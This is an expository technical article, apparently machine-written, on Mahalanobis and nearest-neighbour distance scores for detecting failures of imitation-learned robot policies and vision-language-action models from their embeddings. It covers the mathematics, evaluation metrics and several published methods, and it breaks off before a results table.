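# Mahalanobis and Nearest-Neighbour Distance Scores in Robot Policy Feature Space

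## Robot policies, embeddings and what a distance score measures

A distance score measures how far a learned robot controller's current internal representation of the scene is from representations stored during normal operation. A monitoring program computes the score while the controller runs and raises an alarm when it is large. The score has two main forms. The Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean of the stored data, with each direction scaled by the data's spread along it. The nearest-neighbour distance is measured from the closest stored examples. The alarm is meant to give the robot time to stop, back up or ask a person for help.

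A robot policy is a learned function that maps a robot's observations (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a written instruction) to actions. Most of the policies discussed here come from imitation learning. A human operator steers the robot through a task with a hand-held controller while a computer records the camera images and the operator's actions. Each recording is called a demonstration. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of training as supervised regression, in which the policy learns to reproduce the operator's action from the observation. The number of demonstrations can be small. Chi and colleagues used 136 to teach a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into place, and collected 50 for pouring sauce onto pizza dough.

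A rollout is one execution of the task by the trained policy on its own. "Nominal" behaviour is whatever the monitor treats as normal, usually the demonstrations or a set of successful rollouts. Recent policies usually predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, rather than a single action. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, then takes a new observation and predicts again. Chunking keeps consecutive movements consistent, but errors still compound, which is a long-standing weakness of imitation learning. A slightly wrong movement takes the robot somewhere the operator never went, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the process repeats.

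### From camera image to action

The policy that Chi and colleagues trained for a simulated task named Square makes a convenient example. A robot arm has to pick up a square piece and put it on a peg. Two cameras each deliver a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, which the software trims to 76 by 76. A separate ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) for each camera turns its image into a vector, and the policy does this for the two most recent timesteps. It then joins the vectors end to end. Policies of this kind commonly append the robot's own state as well: in *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026), a door-opening robot has three cameras, and its observation vector is

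o_t = [z_t^(1), z_t^(2), z_t^(3), s_t],

three image vectors followed by the state of the robot at time t.

This joined vector is the embedding, also called the policy's features. The rest of the policy receives information about the scene only through this embedding. A second, much larger network (256 million parameters, compared with 22 million for the image encoders) starts from a chunk of 16 actions filled with random noise and removes the noise in 100 small steps, using the embedding as an input to each. The robot executes 8 of the 16 resulting actions, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. The encoders run once per cycle, regardless of the number of denoising steps, and a monitor can read the embedding they produce without computing it again.

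Chi and colleagues trained the encoders together with the rest of the policy, so the embedding tends to keep information that helped predict the operator's actions and drop the rest. This is the argument for measuring distances between embeddings rather than between raw images, where a moved shadow changes thousands of pixels. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that anomalies in the embedding space indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do.

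A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that also takes a written instruction. In the typical design that *π0* (2024) describes, image encoders map two or three camera images into the same vector space as the words of the instruction. The network also receives the joint angles and one token (a vector that it processes as a unit) for each action in the chunk. In its successor, *π0.5* (2025), a final linear layer converts each action token into a continuous action. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, an 18-layer "action expert" 1,024 numbers wide, and 50 actions per pass. The final layer therefore receives 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

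The word "embedding" refers to vectors from two different parts of a policy. Römer and colleagues use the output of the observation encoder, at the start of the policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use the features just before the last layer, after most of the computation that determines the action. Results for one kind of embedding may not hold for the other.

### The score in general form

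Let e_t be the embedding at time t, and let R = {e_1, …, e_N} be the reference set, the embeddings stored from nominal behaviour (or statistics computed from them, such as a mean). The score is

s_t = d(e_t, R),

where d is some measure of the distance between one vector and a set of vectors. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that s_t exceeds a threshold η_t, which may be constant or may change over the course of the task.

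Anyone using such a score must still choose where the embedding comes from, what R contains, which distance d to use and where to set the threshold. Most choices of d in this literature are variants of the Mahalanobis distance or of the distance to the k nearest neighbours. The threshold usually comes from a calibration set, which is a further batch of successful rollouts. It is often set with conformal prediction, a procedure that bounds the rate of false alarms. A score has no natural unit, so a value of 40 is high or low only compared with the scores of successful rollouts.

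### A rollout in which the object slips

Suppose the reference set for the Square policy holds only embeddings from successful demonstrations. At the start of a rollout, the arm hovers over the table. Many demonstrations began this way, so the current embedding falls among theirs and the score is low. The gripper then descends, closes on the square and lifts it. The embedding is now far from where it started, but the nearest-neighbour score stays low because the embedding is still close to others from the demonstrations.

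Then the square slips out. At the next cycle, the cameras show an empty raised gripper and the square on the table, and the fingers have closed further than the square would have allowed. Each of these facts may occur somewhere in the demonstrations, but the combination does not. The new embedding is some distance from even the closest stored ones, so the score jumps past the threshold and the robot halts. Without an alarm, the policy might have carried on. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, shows simulated rollouts in which two models missed their grasp and went on to the placing motion anyway.

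The score can lag behind events because the embedding changes only when the policy processes a new observation. Chi and colleagues' real robots ran at ten actions per second and mostly executed eight actions per chunk, so up to 0.8 seconds could pass between a slip and the first score to reflect it.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, monitored policies on this same Square task and found that their score jumped abruptly when the gripper lost its hold. That score was learned by a separate neural network that estimates how probable an observation is. On the same task, a plain distance to cluster centres separated failed from successful rollouts poorly and missed most of the failures. *SAFE* offers more direct evidence that the embedding itself moves. In a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of a VLA's features, a rollout stayed among the successful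 ones until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into a region that also contained failed rollouts from many tasks. However, t-SNE is known to distort distances, so a visible gap in the projection does not guarantee a usable one in the full space.

### The assumption, and where it fails

The formula for s_t includes neither the actions nor whether the task succeeded, so the method has to assume that unfamiliar embeddings accompany unreliable actions. There is good reason to believe this some of the time. Training constrains the policy's output only near the embeddings that occurred in training, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. Demonstrations in imitation learning are also successes by construction, so Xu and colleagues argue that a failed execution is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. And because errors compound, a policy that has strayed tends to stray further.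 It also seems right, as Römer and colleagues note, that recent policies often recover from brief departures from familiar observations, and that the real danger is a run of consecutive unfamiliar ones.

The assumption that novelty signals failure can be wrong in two ways, because novelty can be harmless and failures can look familiar. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measured harmless novelty on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. With box sizes absent from the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, but three detectors based on embedding similarity raised false alarms on all of those successes. On familiar boxes, the same detectors had raised no alarm on at least 95% of successful rollouts. A similar detector did well on another of Agia's tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, because unfamiliar states and failures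 happened to coincide there. *SAFE* argues that treating every unseen scenario as a failure is too restrictive for VLAs, which people use to attempt new things. Failures that look familiar include a robot stalling in place or smoothly setting an object down in the wrong spot. Seligmann and colleagues report that their own detector can miss confident stopping and ignored instructions, since neither the features nor the actions need look unusual.

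A distance score also reflects only what the encoder represents, so two scenes with the same embedding get the same score for any choice of d and R.

### Why people use such scores anyway

The main attraction of distance scores is that they need no examples of failure. A failure classifier needs them for training, and producing them can damage the robot and its surroundings. It is also unclear when enough failures have been collected. For the Square task alone, Xu and colleagues describe how a single policy might drop the piece early, drop it late, fail to pick it up, or set it on the peg at several wrong angles. They also cite an earlier system that collected about 2,000 trajectories, or about two hours of robot time, to train its failure classifier.

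The second attraction of distance scores is speed. Seligmann and colleagues combine a Mahalanobis distance with a check that successive action chunks agree. On one graphics card, adding both lengthened an inference step from 77 to 78 milliseconds for the π0.5 model and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA, a smaller VLA. Methods that judge a policy by sampling many actions and comparing them are far slower. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for one that draws 256 samples, though on different hardware and with a different policy.

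The learned score of Xu and colleagues also has both advantages. It trains only on successes, and it took 0.04 seconds per step on Square. But a distance score doesn't require training and tuning an extra network.

### How to rate a score

A threshold turns a score into a detector, which raises an alarm when the score crosses it. Three quantities measure the detector's performance. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of failed rollouts that set off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failed rollouts. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts that set off an alarm. Because a single crossing makes a successful rollout a false positive, *SAFE* rates each rollout by its highest score.

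In an invented example of eight rollouts, the three that failed had highest scores of 9, 6 and 4, and the five that succeeded had highest scores of 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Threshold | Rollouts flagged | Of which failures | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The best row depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. To compare scores without weighing those errors, researchers vary the threshold over all values. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Here the failure has the higher score in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A random score gets 0.5.

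The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUCPR. A common way to compute it is to lower the threshold, record the precision each time another failure is flagged, and average those values, which here gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76. A random score has an AUCPR roughly equal to the share of failures in the data, here 3/8.

Suppose the policy improves until there are ten times as many successes, with the same spread of scores, for the same three failures. The AUROC stays at 0.80, but the AUCPR drops to 0.43 because every threshold low enough to flag the second failure now also flags ten successes. An AUCPR from a policy that fails half the time therefore can't be compared with one from a policy that fails rarely, even if the two monitors are equally good at separating failures from successes.

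Neither area reflects when the alarm comes. An alarm in the last second of a failed rollout counts as much as one at the moment of the slip, so most of these studies also report a detection time.

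## The Mahalanobis distance to a single fitted Gaussian

The most compact way to store a reference set is to keep only its mean and covariance. With N reference embeddings of d numbers each, the two stored quantities are

μ = (e_1 + … + e_N) / N

Σ = [(e_1 − μ)(e_1 − μ)ᵀ + … + (e_N − μ)(e_N − μ)ᵀ] / (N − 1).

The covariance Σ is a table with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an embedding e is

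D²(e) = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ).

An engineer computes μ and Σ⁻¹ once, before the robot starts. After that, the monitor computes each score with one matrix multiplication and no longer needs the reference embeddings.

### Derivation from the Gaussian density

Suppose the reference embeddings follow a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to d dimensions. The logarithm of its density at e is

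log p(e) = −½ D²(e) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on e, so an alarm that goes off when D² exceeds some value is the same as one that goes off when the fitted density drops below some value. We can compute D² for data of any shape, but a large D² reliably indicates that e is improbable only if the Gaussian roughly fits the data.

Some authors report D², some its square root D, and some −D². The choice doesn't change which of two embeddings looks more unusual, but it matters when a monitor sums scores over a rollout, because summing D² gives more weight to a single extreme timestep than summing D does.

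### Whitening, and an example in two dimensions

Take two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). One embedding lies at an offset of (2, 0) from the mean and another at (0, 2). Both are 2 units away in ordinary Euclidean distance, but

D²(2, 0) = 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1

D²(0, 2) = 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

The first embedding is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common for Gaussian data, but the second is four standard deviations away, which is very rare.

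Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives the same result. The offsets become (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their ordinary squared lengths are 1 and 16. When features are correlated, the same trick needs a rotation as well. Statisticians call the combined operation whitening: it turns the data into a round cloud with uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. As *ReMaD* (2026), a method for fitting the distance to a new dataset without retraining the network, puts it, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening. Written out along the principal directions of the data,

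D²(e) = a_1²/λ_1 + a_2²/λ_2 + … + a_d²/λ_d,

where λ_j is the variance of the reference data along direction j and a_j is the offset of e along it.

The rotation lets the score detect unusual combinations of features. Turning the example by 45 degrees gives both features a variance of 2.125 and a covariance of 1.875. They could be the height of the gripper and the height of the object it is carrying, which mostly rise together. An offset of about (1.41, 1.41) puts both heights above average and gives a D² of 1. An offset of (1.41, −1.41) means a high gripper and a low object, roughly as with the dropped square in the earlier example, and gives a D² of 16. A score that scaled each feature separately and ignored the covariance would give both offsets the same value, 1.88.

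### How large a normal distance is

After whitening, each of the d coordinates has a variance of 1 and contributes 1 to D² on average, so the squared distance of a nominal embedding averages d. This holds for any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the data are Gaussian, D² also follows a chi-squared distribution with a variance of 2d.

For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, D² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so D almost always falls between 30 and 34. A distance of 32 is thus entirely ordinary in 1,024 dimensions, though it would be absurd in two. (New embeddings average somewhat more than d when μ and Σ come from a small sample, an effect that belongs with the later discussion of dataset size.)

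In many dimensions, almost all Gaussian data lie in a thin shell around the mean, far from the mean itself. An embedding exactly at μ would therefore be very unusual, yet it gets a score of zero, the most normal score possible. An alarm that triggers only on large distances can't detect it.

### When the covariance has no inverse

The fitted covariance Σ has no inverse when there are no more samples than dimensions. For example, three points in three-dimensional space always lie in a plane, so their variance perpendicular to that plane is zero. In general, the N deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most N − 1 directions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which applies the score to text classifiers with few training examples, states this limit as a rank of at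 most min(N − 1, d). When N ≤ d, at least one λ_j is therefore zero, and the formula for D² divides by zero.

A robot produces many embeddings per rollout, but consecutive ones are often nearly identical, so even a few thousand may have almost no variance in many directions. Even if Σ is invertible, its inverse may then have extremely large entries.

A common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, giving Σ + εI. Every λ_j becomes λ_j + ε, so none of them is zero. The table shows the effect when the two-dimensional example gains a third feature that never changed in the reference data. The variances are then 4, 0.25 and 0, and the table gives D² for an offset of 2 in each direction.

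| ε | Offset along variance 4 | Offset along variance 0.25 | Offset along the unused direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 15.99 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 15.38 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

A small ε barely changes the score in the directions that the data used, but the score in the unused direction is 4/ε, which depends almost entirely on the chosen value of ε. With a large ε, all directions count about equally, and *XOOD* (2022), an image-classification method that uses this repair, notes that the score becomes roughly proportional to the Euclidean distance. *XOOD* standardises its inputs first so that a given constant has a consistent effect. On raw embeddings, an ε of 0.01 could be negligible for one policy and overwhelming for another.

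Shrinkage avoids that problem by tying the added amount to the scale of the data:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I.

Here tr Σ / d is the average variance over all directions, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the three variances of the example become 3.74, 0.37 and 0.14, so an offset of 2 in the unused direction gives a D² of about 28. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), a study of anomaly detection in images, chooses the amount of shrinkage with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that minimises the expected error of the covariance estimate. That amount may not be the one that best separates failures from successes.

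Another option is to drop the unused directions. The pseudo-inverse does this for directions with exactly zero variance, and *ReMaD* goes further by keeping only the k directions with the most variance. *ReMaD* argues that near-zero variances magnify irrelevant features and fill the score with noise. For a robot monitor, however, truncation risks discarding directions that reveal failures. If every demonstration kept the object in the gripper, a dropped object may show up in a direction that had little variance in the reference data. A truncated score would miss the drop, whereas a lightly regularised score would rise sharply.

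In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) fitted a Gaussian to the features of a network that outlines the liver in MRI scans. They had 337 training scans, and the inverse covariance took up 75.5 gigabytes, which implies something like 100,000 features per scan. The average distance was 1,203 for the training scans and about 1.5 billion for the test scans, whether the network had outlined the liver well or badly. The distance detected bad outlines with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

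The test scans came from a different source than the training scans. The Mahalanobis distance magnified this difference along directions in which the training data did not vary, which probably hid the difference it was meant to detect. When Woodland and colleagues reduced the features to 256 principal components before computing the distance, the AUROC rose to 0.93 and the computation time fell from over two and a half hours to under three seconds. The 0.93 is somewhat optimistic because they chose the number of components that scored best on the same 27 test scans.

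### Origin in image classification

Using this distance on neural-network features goes back to Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Working with image classifiers, they computed a mean μ_c of the training images' features for each class c, and one covariance Σ shared by all classes. The score of a new image is its distance to the closest class mean.

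Their full method repeated the calculation at several layers of the network, giving L × K Gaussians for L layers and K classes, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024). It also shifted each image slightly towards its closest class before scoring it. It then combined the layers' scores using weights that a logistic regression learned from a mixture of ordinary and out-of-distribution images, as *Igeood* (2022) explains. Robot monitors try to do without such out-of-distribution examples. *Igeood* also notes that the covariance often lacked full rank, so the method used a pseudo-inverse.

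Lee and colleagues had reason to expect Gaussians, because Gaussian classes that share Σ lead to a classifier of the same form as softmax, the standard last layer of such networks. The term eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e is the same for every class, so it cancels when one computes the probability of each class given e, leaving a linear function of e for each class. They also checked the assumption by assigning images to the class with the nearest mean. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the results were comparable to those of the softmax layer or better.

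Neither argument shows that the features are Gaussian. Gaussian classes lead to a softmax, but a softmax can also be used with features that have many other distributions. Nearest-mean classification only requires the right mean to be the closest one, whereas an alarm threshold depends on how often ordinary data fall far from every mean. Woodland and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in which classifier embeddings failed statistical tests of normality.

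*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) uses the lengths of feature vectors to examine how the assumption fails. In high dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length, for the same reason that D² clusters around d. Müller and Hein simulated lengths from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier with 1,024 features, and compared them with the actual lengths. The actual lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. The lengths for ViT-augreg, an older vision transformer with carefully tuned training, came close to the Gaussian prediction.

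The poor fit coincided with worse detection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the score also accepted 58.2% of out-of-distribution images on SwinV2-B, against 31.3% on the older model, even though SwinV2-B classified images more accurately. Images with short feature vectors tended to pass as normal whether or not they belonged to the training distribution. Plain black or single-colour images often have short feature vectors, so the score can miss them. A robot camera that goes dark would produce such an image, though Müller and Hein did not test robot policies. To fix the problem, they divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian, which consistently improved detection across 44 classifiers.

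A poor Gaussian fit does not necessarily cause more false alarms if the threshold comes from a calibration set, because the threshold then adjusts to the scores of successful rollouts. However, heavy tails in those scores raise the threshold, so the detector misses more failures.

The case for Gaussians is weaker for a robot policy. A policy that outputs continuous actions has no softmax over classes, so the argument from the softmax doesn't apply, and there are no class labels from which to compute the means. Seligmann and colleagues instead fit a separate Gaussian at each token position. A simpler option is to fit one Gaussian to all the embeddings, but embeddings from different stages of a task may form several clusters with a mean that lies between them.

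### The embedding baselines in Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested Mahalanobis scores from a single pooled Gaussian on robots, as baselines for its own monitor, Sentinel. One part of Sentinel, STAC, checks whether successive action chunks agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to detect lack of progress in video of the robot. The Mahalanobis baselines are the embedding detectors that raised the false alarms on unfamiliar box sizes, which the paper also reports.

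The policy for the box-closing task takes point clouds, sets of 3D points on the surfaces of objects, instead of camera images. Agia and colleagues chose them because a box that is 5% larger may hardly stand out in an image. An encoder turns the current and previous point clouds into an embedding. The reference set contains embeddings from 50 successful rollouts, and the score at each policy cycle is D, the square root form. The monitor adds up these scores from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes the 95th percentile of the final totals of the same 50 rollouts. A running total can catch a rollout that is slightly unusual for a long time, which a threshold on single scores would miss.

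Using the same rollouts for the reference and the threshold would normally make the threshold too low, because each embedding would help define the Gaussian used to score it. Agia and colleagues therefore scored each rollout against a Gaussian fitted to the other 49.

They also tried replacing the Mahalanobis distance with scores based on the 1, 5 or 10 closest reference embeddings, using either Euclidean distance or cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). They found the Mahalanobis distance "the most stable", but they mention this in an appendix without defining stability, so this is weak evidence of which distance detects more failures. Adding the positions of the robots' hands to the embedding made no difference.

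Two other baselines used the same score and calibration on camera images, but replaced the policy's encoder with a general-purpose one, either CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, or a ResNet-18. The table compares all three baselines with the main variant of STAC. Each time is the average delay before the alarm in failed rollouts, out of a maximum of 24 seconds.

| Detector | Familiar boxes: recall | False-positive rate | Time (s) | Unfamiliar sizes: recall | False-positive rate | Time (s) |
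|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder | 0.25 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.05 | 15.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 17.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.5 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.06 | 7.2 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 14.7 |

The three embedding scores flagged every rollout on unfamiliar sizes, so their perfect recall there is uninformative. With both conditions pooled, their accuracy was 78% to 79%, compared with 96% for STAC. Although the policy encoder's pooled recall was 0.94, it missed three quarters of the failures on familiar boxes, its worst result. That fraction probably rests on few cases, because the policy failed in only 9% of those rollouts.

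The policy runs one cycle every 0.8 seconds, so the alarm at 1.6 seconds came after about two scores. Those were enough to exceed a total that 95% of the successful rollouts never reached. The first embeddings must have been many times farther from the mean than normal ones. This would be expected if a new box size moves the embedding along directions in which the reference data hardly varied, but Agia and colleagues did not examine the covariance to check. The image-based scores took longer to react, which fits the paper's reason for choosing point clouds.

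Some of the late alarms on familiar boxes, at 16 to 18 seconds, may reflect the length of the rollout more than anything unusual in it. An ordinary embedding has a distance of around √d, so the running total grows by about that much per cycle no matter what the robot is doing, and it partly measures elapsed time. Successful rollouts can end early, while failed ones run to the 24-second limit. Duration can't explain everything, however, because the policy encoder would then have caught the other failures too.

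## One Gaussian per action token in vision-language-action models

The Sentinel baselines fitted one Gaussian to all embeddings from the start of the policy. Seligmann and colleagues instead fit a separate Gaussian for each action in the chunk, using the features that enter the policy's last layer. They call the resulting distance score the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), and it is one of the two scores in VLA-FAIL.

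### Removing random variation from the features

The VLAs in their experiments generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts from a chunk of random numbers, a_0, and turns it into a chunk of actions over several steps. At each step, the network takes the observation o, the current chunk a_t and a time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished actions. It outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which to change the chunk. Training, as Rao, Zhao and colleagues explain in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), mixes a demonstrated chunk a_1 with noise,

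a_t = t a_1 + (1 − t) a_0,

and the network learns to predict a_1 − a_0 from the mixture and the observation.

The features therefore depend on the noise as well as on the scene, and two passes over the same camera images give different features. A Gaussian fitted to them would count this random variation as normal spread, which could hide a real change in the scene. Seligmann and colleagues remove it by drawing one noise chunk, a_0*, and using it for every observation, both when they fit the Gaussians and when the robot runs:

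f*(o) = f(o, t = 0, a_0*).

The monitor uses t = 0 because the chunk is then pure noise for every observation, whereas the half-finished chunks at later times depend on the observation. For example, a chunk that is becoming a reach to the left doesn't match an image of an object on the right. If the monitor fed the same half-finished chunk to the network with every image, some of the pairs would be unlike anything in training, and the distance would rise for a reason unrelated to the scene.

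The formula that Rao and colleagues derive for the velocity also shows what the network should compute at that moment. Since the noise is independent of the demonstrated action, the ideal output at t = 0 is

v(o, a_0*, 0) = E[a_1 | o] − a_0*,

the average demonstrated chunk for this observation minus a constant. The features must contain at least enough information to produce that average. But if demonstrators sometimes went left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the average lies in between, and the features at t = 0 need not reveal which way the policy will go.

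Computing f*(o) takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with action generation. A policy that always starts from a_0* does not need this pass, but its behaviour is less varied.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a fixed noise chunk, but one of its scores uses the features from the ninth of ten steps. By then the chunk has adapted to the current observation, so the mismatch doesn't arise, but computing the score requires nine passes through the part of the network that generates actions.

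### A mean and covariance for each position

Let f*_h(o) be the feature vector at token position h in a chunk of H actions. After fine-tuning the policy, Seligmann and colleagues run it once over all the fine-tuning data and compute a mean μ_h and a covariance Σ_h for each position. The score is

LLMD(o) = max over h of (f*_h(o) − μ_h)ᵀ (Σ_h + εI)⁻¹ (f*_h(o) − μ_h).

Their version of π0.5 predicts 20 actions per chunk and X-VLA predicts 30, with 1,024 features per action in both. For π0.5, the monitor therefore stores 20 means and 20 covariance matrices, and each matrix has about a million entries. The monitor takes the maximum score across positions, so a single unusual position can raise the alarm. Unlike Sentinel, which keeps a running total, LLMD does not sum or smooth scores over time.

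The constant ε is 10⁻⁶, and Seligmann and colleagues say it needs no tuning because it is only there to make the covariance invertible. With ε this small, the distance still gives great weight to directions in which the fine-tuning data hardly varied, as in the earlier table of ε values.

Separate statistics for each position can be useful even though the same linear layer converts every token into an action. The features contain values left over from earlier layers, which the last layer learns to ignore, and these values can differ between positions even when the actions don't. Seligmann and colleagues also suggest that actions further in the future are harder to predict and need different features.

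Pooling the positions hides such differences. For example, a single feature might have a mean of −3 at the first position and 3 at the second, with a variance of 0.25 at each. The pooled data would then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.25. A value of 0 at the first position is six standard deviations from that position's mean, so its D² is 36. Under the pooled Gaussian, its D² is 0, the least anomalous score possible.

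### The link to a Bayesian last layer

Seligmann and colleagues note that LLMD is closely related to the last-layer Laplace approximation, a method for estimating a network's uncertainty. This method treats the features as fixed and estimates how precisely the training data determine the last layer's weights.

The last layer computes each output as y = wᵀφ + b, where φ is a feature vector. Suppose we fit w and b by Bayesian linear regression to N training vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ. The outputs have noise of variance σ², and the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²/(Nε). The remaining uncertainty about the weights is then a Gaussian with covariance

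Cov(w) = (σ²/N) (Σ + εI)⁻¹.

For a new vector φ, the variance of the predicted output is

Var(y | φ) = σ² [1 + 1/N + D²(φ)/N],

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the same ε. The first term is the noise in the output itself, the second comes from uncertainty about b, and the third comes from uncertainty about w. Since N and σ² are constant once the model has been fitted, ranking embeddings by variance is the same as ranking them by D². The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the corresponding identity for the training points of an ordinary regression.

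The two match because the training data barely constrain the weights in directions where the features hardly varied. Many settings of those weights fit the data equally well but give different outputs for an embedding far out in such a direction. With 10,000 training vectors, a D² of 1,000, which is ordinary in 1,024 dimensions, raises the variance by only 10%. A D² of 100,000 makes the variance eleven times as large, so the typical error is more than three times as large.

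For neural networks, *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives the covariance of the last-layer weights as (H + λI)⁻¹, where H is now the curvature of the training loss. Flow matching trains with a squared error, for which H is proportional to the sum of φφᵀ over the training data, so the covariance has the same form as in the regression formula.

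The match with LLMD is only approximate, however. Training used many noise samples and all times t, whereas LLMD uses one sample at t = 0. And because all token positions share one last layer, the Bayesian calculation would pool their features into one covariance. The Bayesian argument therefore supports measuring a Mahalanobis distance on these features, but not using separate statistics for each position, even though pooling did worse in the experiments below.

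Like any distance score, this variance stays low when the earlier layers map an unfamiliar scene to familiar features, which Keller and colleagues call feature collapse. The demonstrated actions also enter the formula only through σ², so the variance doesn't measure whether the action the policy learned is good.

Keller and colleagues replace the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose variance is low near any training embedding and high far from all of them. A new embedding between two clusters of training data can therefore get a high score even if it is close to the overall mean. On SmolVLA, a small VLA, their scores ranked tasks by success rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies did. Ranking tasks is easier than detecting when a rollout goes wrong, and they found that random variation in execution made rankings within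 a task hard to assess.

### Six real tasks and a simulated benchmark

Seligmann and colleagues tested LLMD on π0.5, with 3.6 billion parameters, and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion. They used 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a real robot arm:

- Blocks: stack one small wooden block on another.
- Drawer: open a drawer, put all the red cubes in it and close it.
- Cups: put any cup into a larger one, with five sizes to choose from.
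- Kitchen: take the lid off a toy pot, move a carrot into it, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
- Stack T: stand a T-shaped object upright and place another on top.
- Mixer: open a toy mixer, insert the cup that the instruction names and close it.

They ran most policies roughly 80 times per task, about 50 from familiar starting layouts and 30 from unfamiliar ones, such as a moved toy kitchen or differently coloured blocks. Every layout was solvable. They scored each set of rollouts with three different noise chunks to see how much the choice of a_0* mattered.

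All rollouts ran to the time limit, even after a success, and the robot had learned to return to its home position and wait there. Successful and failed rollouts therefore have the same length, which avoids the problem with rollout length in Sentinel's running totals.

They also used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs a set of household manipulation tasks. It provided about 2,300 to 2,460 rollouts in each of four task groups.

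### Measuring early detection

Besides AUCPR, Seligmann and colleagues use a new measure, the area under the penalised detection time curve (AUCPDT), in which earlier alarms give lower, better scores. They rescale each rollout's length to 1. At a given threshold, a failed rollout's detection time is the time of its first alarm, or 1 if there is none, and the penalised detection time is the average over all failed rollouts. They plot this average against precision, drop any threshold if another is both more precise and faster, and take the area under the resulting step curve from a precision equal to the failure rate up to 1.

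In the earlier example of eight rollouts with three failures, suppose the threshold of 8 flags its one failure after 40% of the rollout. The other two failures count as 1, so the average is (0.4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.80. Suppose the thresholds of 5.5 and 3.5, which have precisions of 0.67 and 0.60, give averages of 0.63 and 0.50. If these are the only useful thresholds,

AUCPDT = (0.60 − 0.375) × 0.50 + (0.67 − 0.60) × 0.63 + (1 − 0.67) × 0.80 ≈ 0.42.

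The area starts at the failure rate because a detector that always raises an alarm at the first moment already has that precision. A detector that never gives a useful alarm gets an AUCPDT equal to the success rate (1 minus the failure rate), here 0.625. An AUCPDT of 0.10 is therefore excellent for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time but mediocre for one that succeeds 20% of the time.

AUCPDT can be computed without a human judging when a rollout began to fail. That judgement would be somewhat arbitrary here because the policies could retry a step any number of times.

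### Results on the real robot

The table compares one Gaussian for all positions with one per position. The chance level for AUCPR equals the failure rate, and the worst possible AUCPDT equals the success rate.

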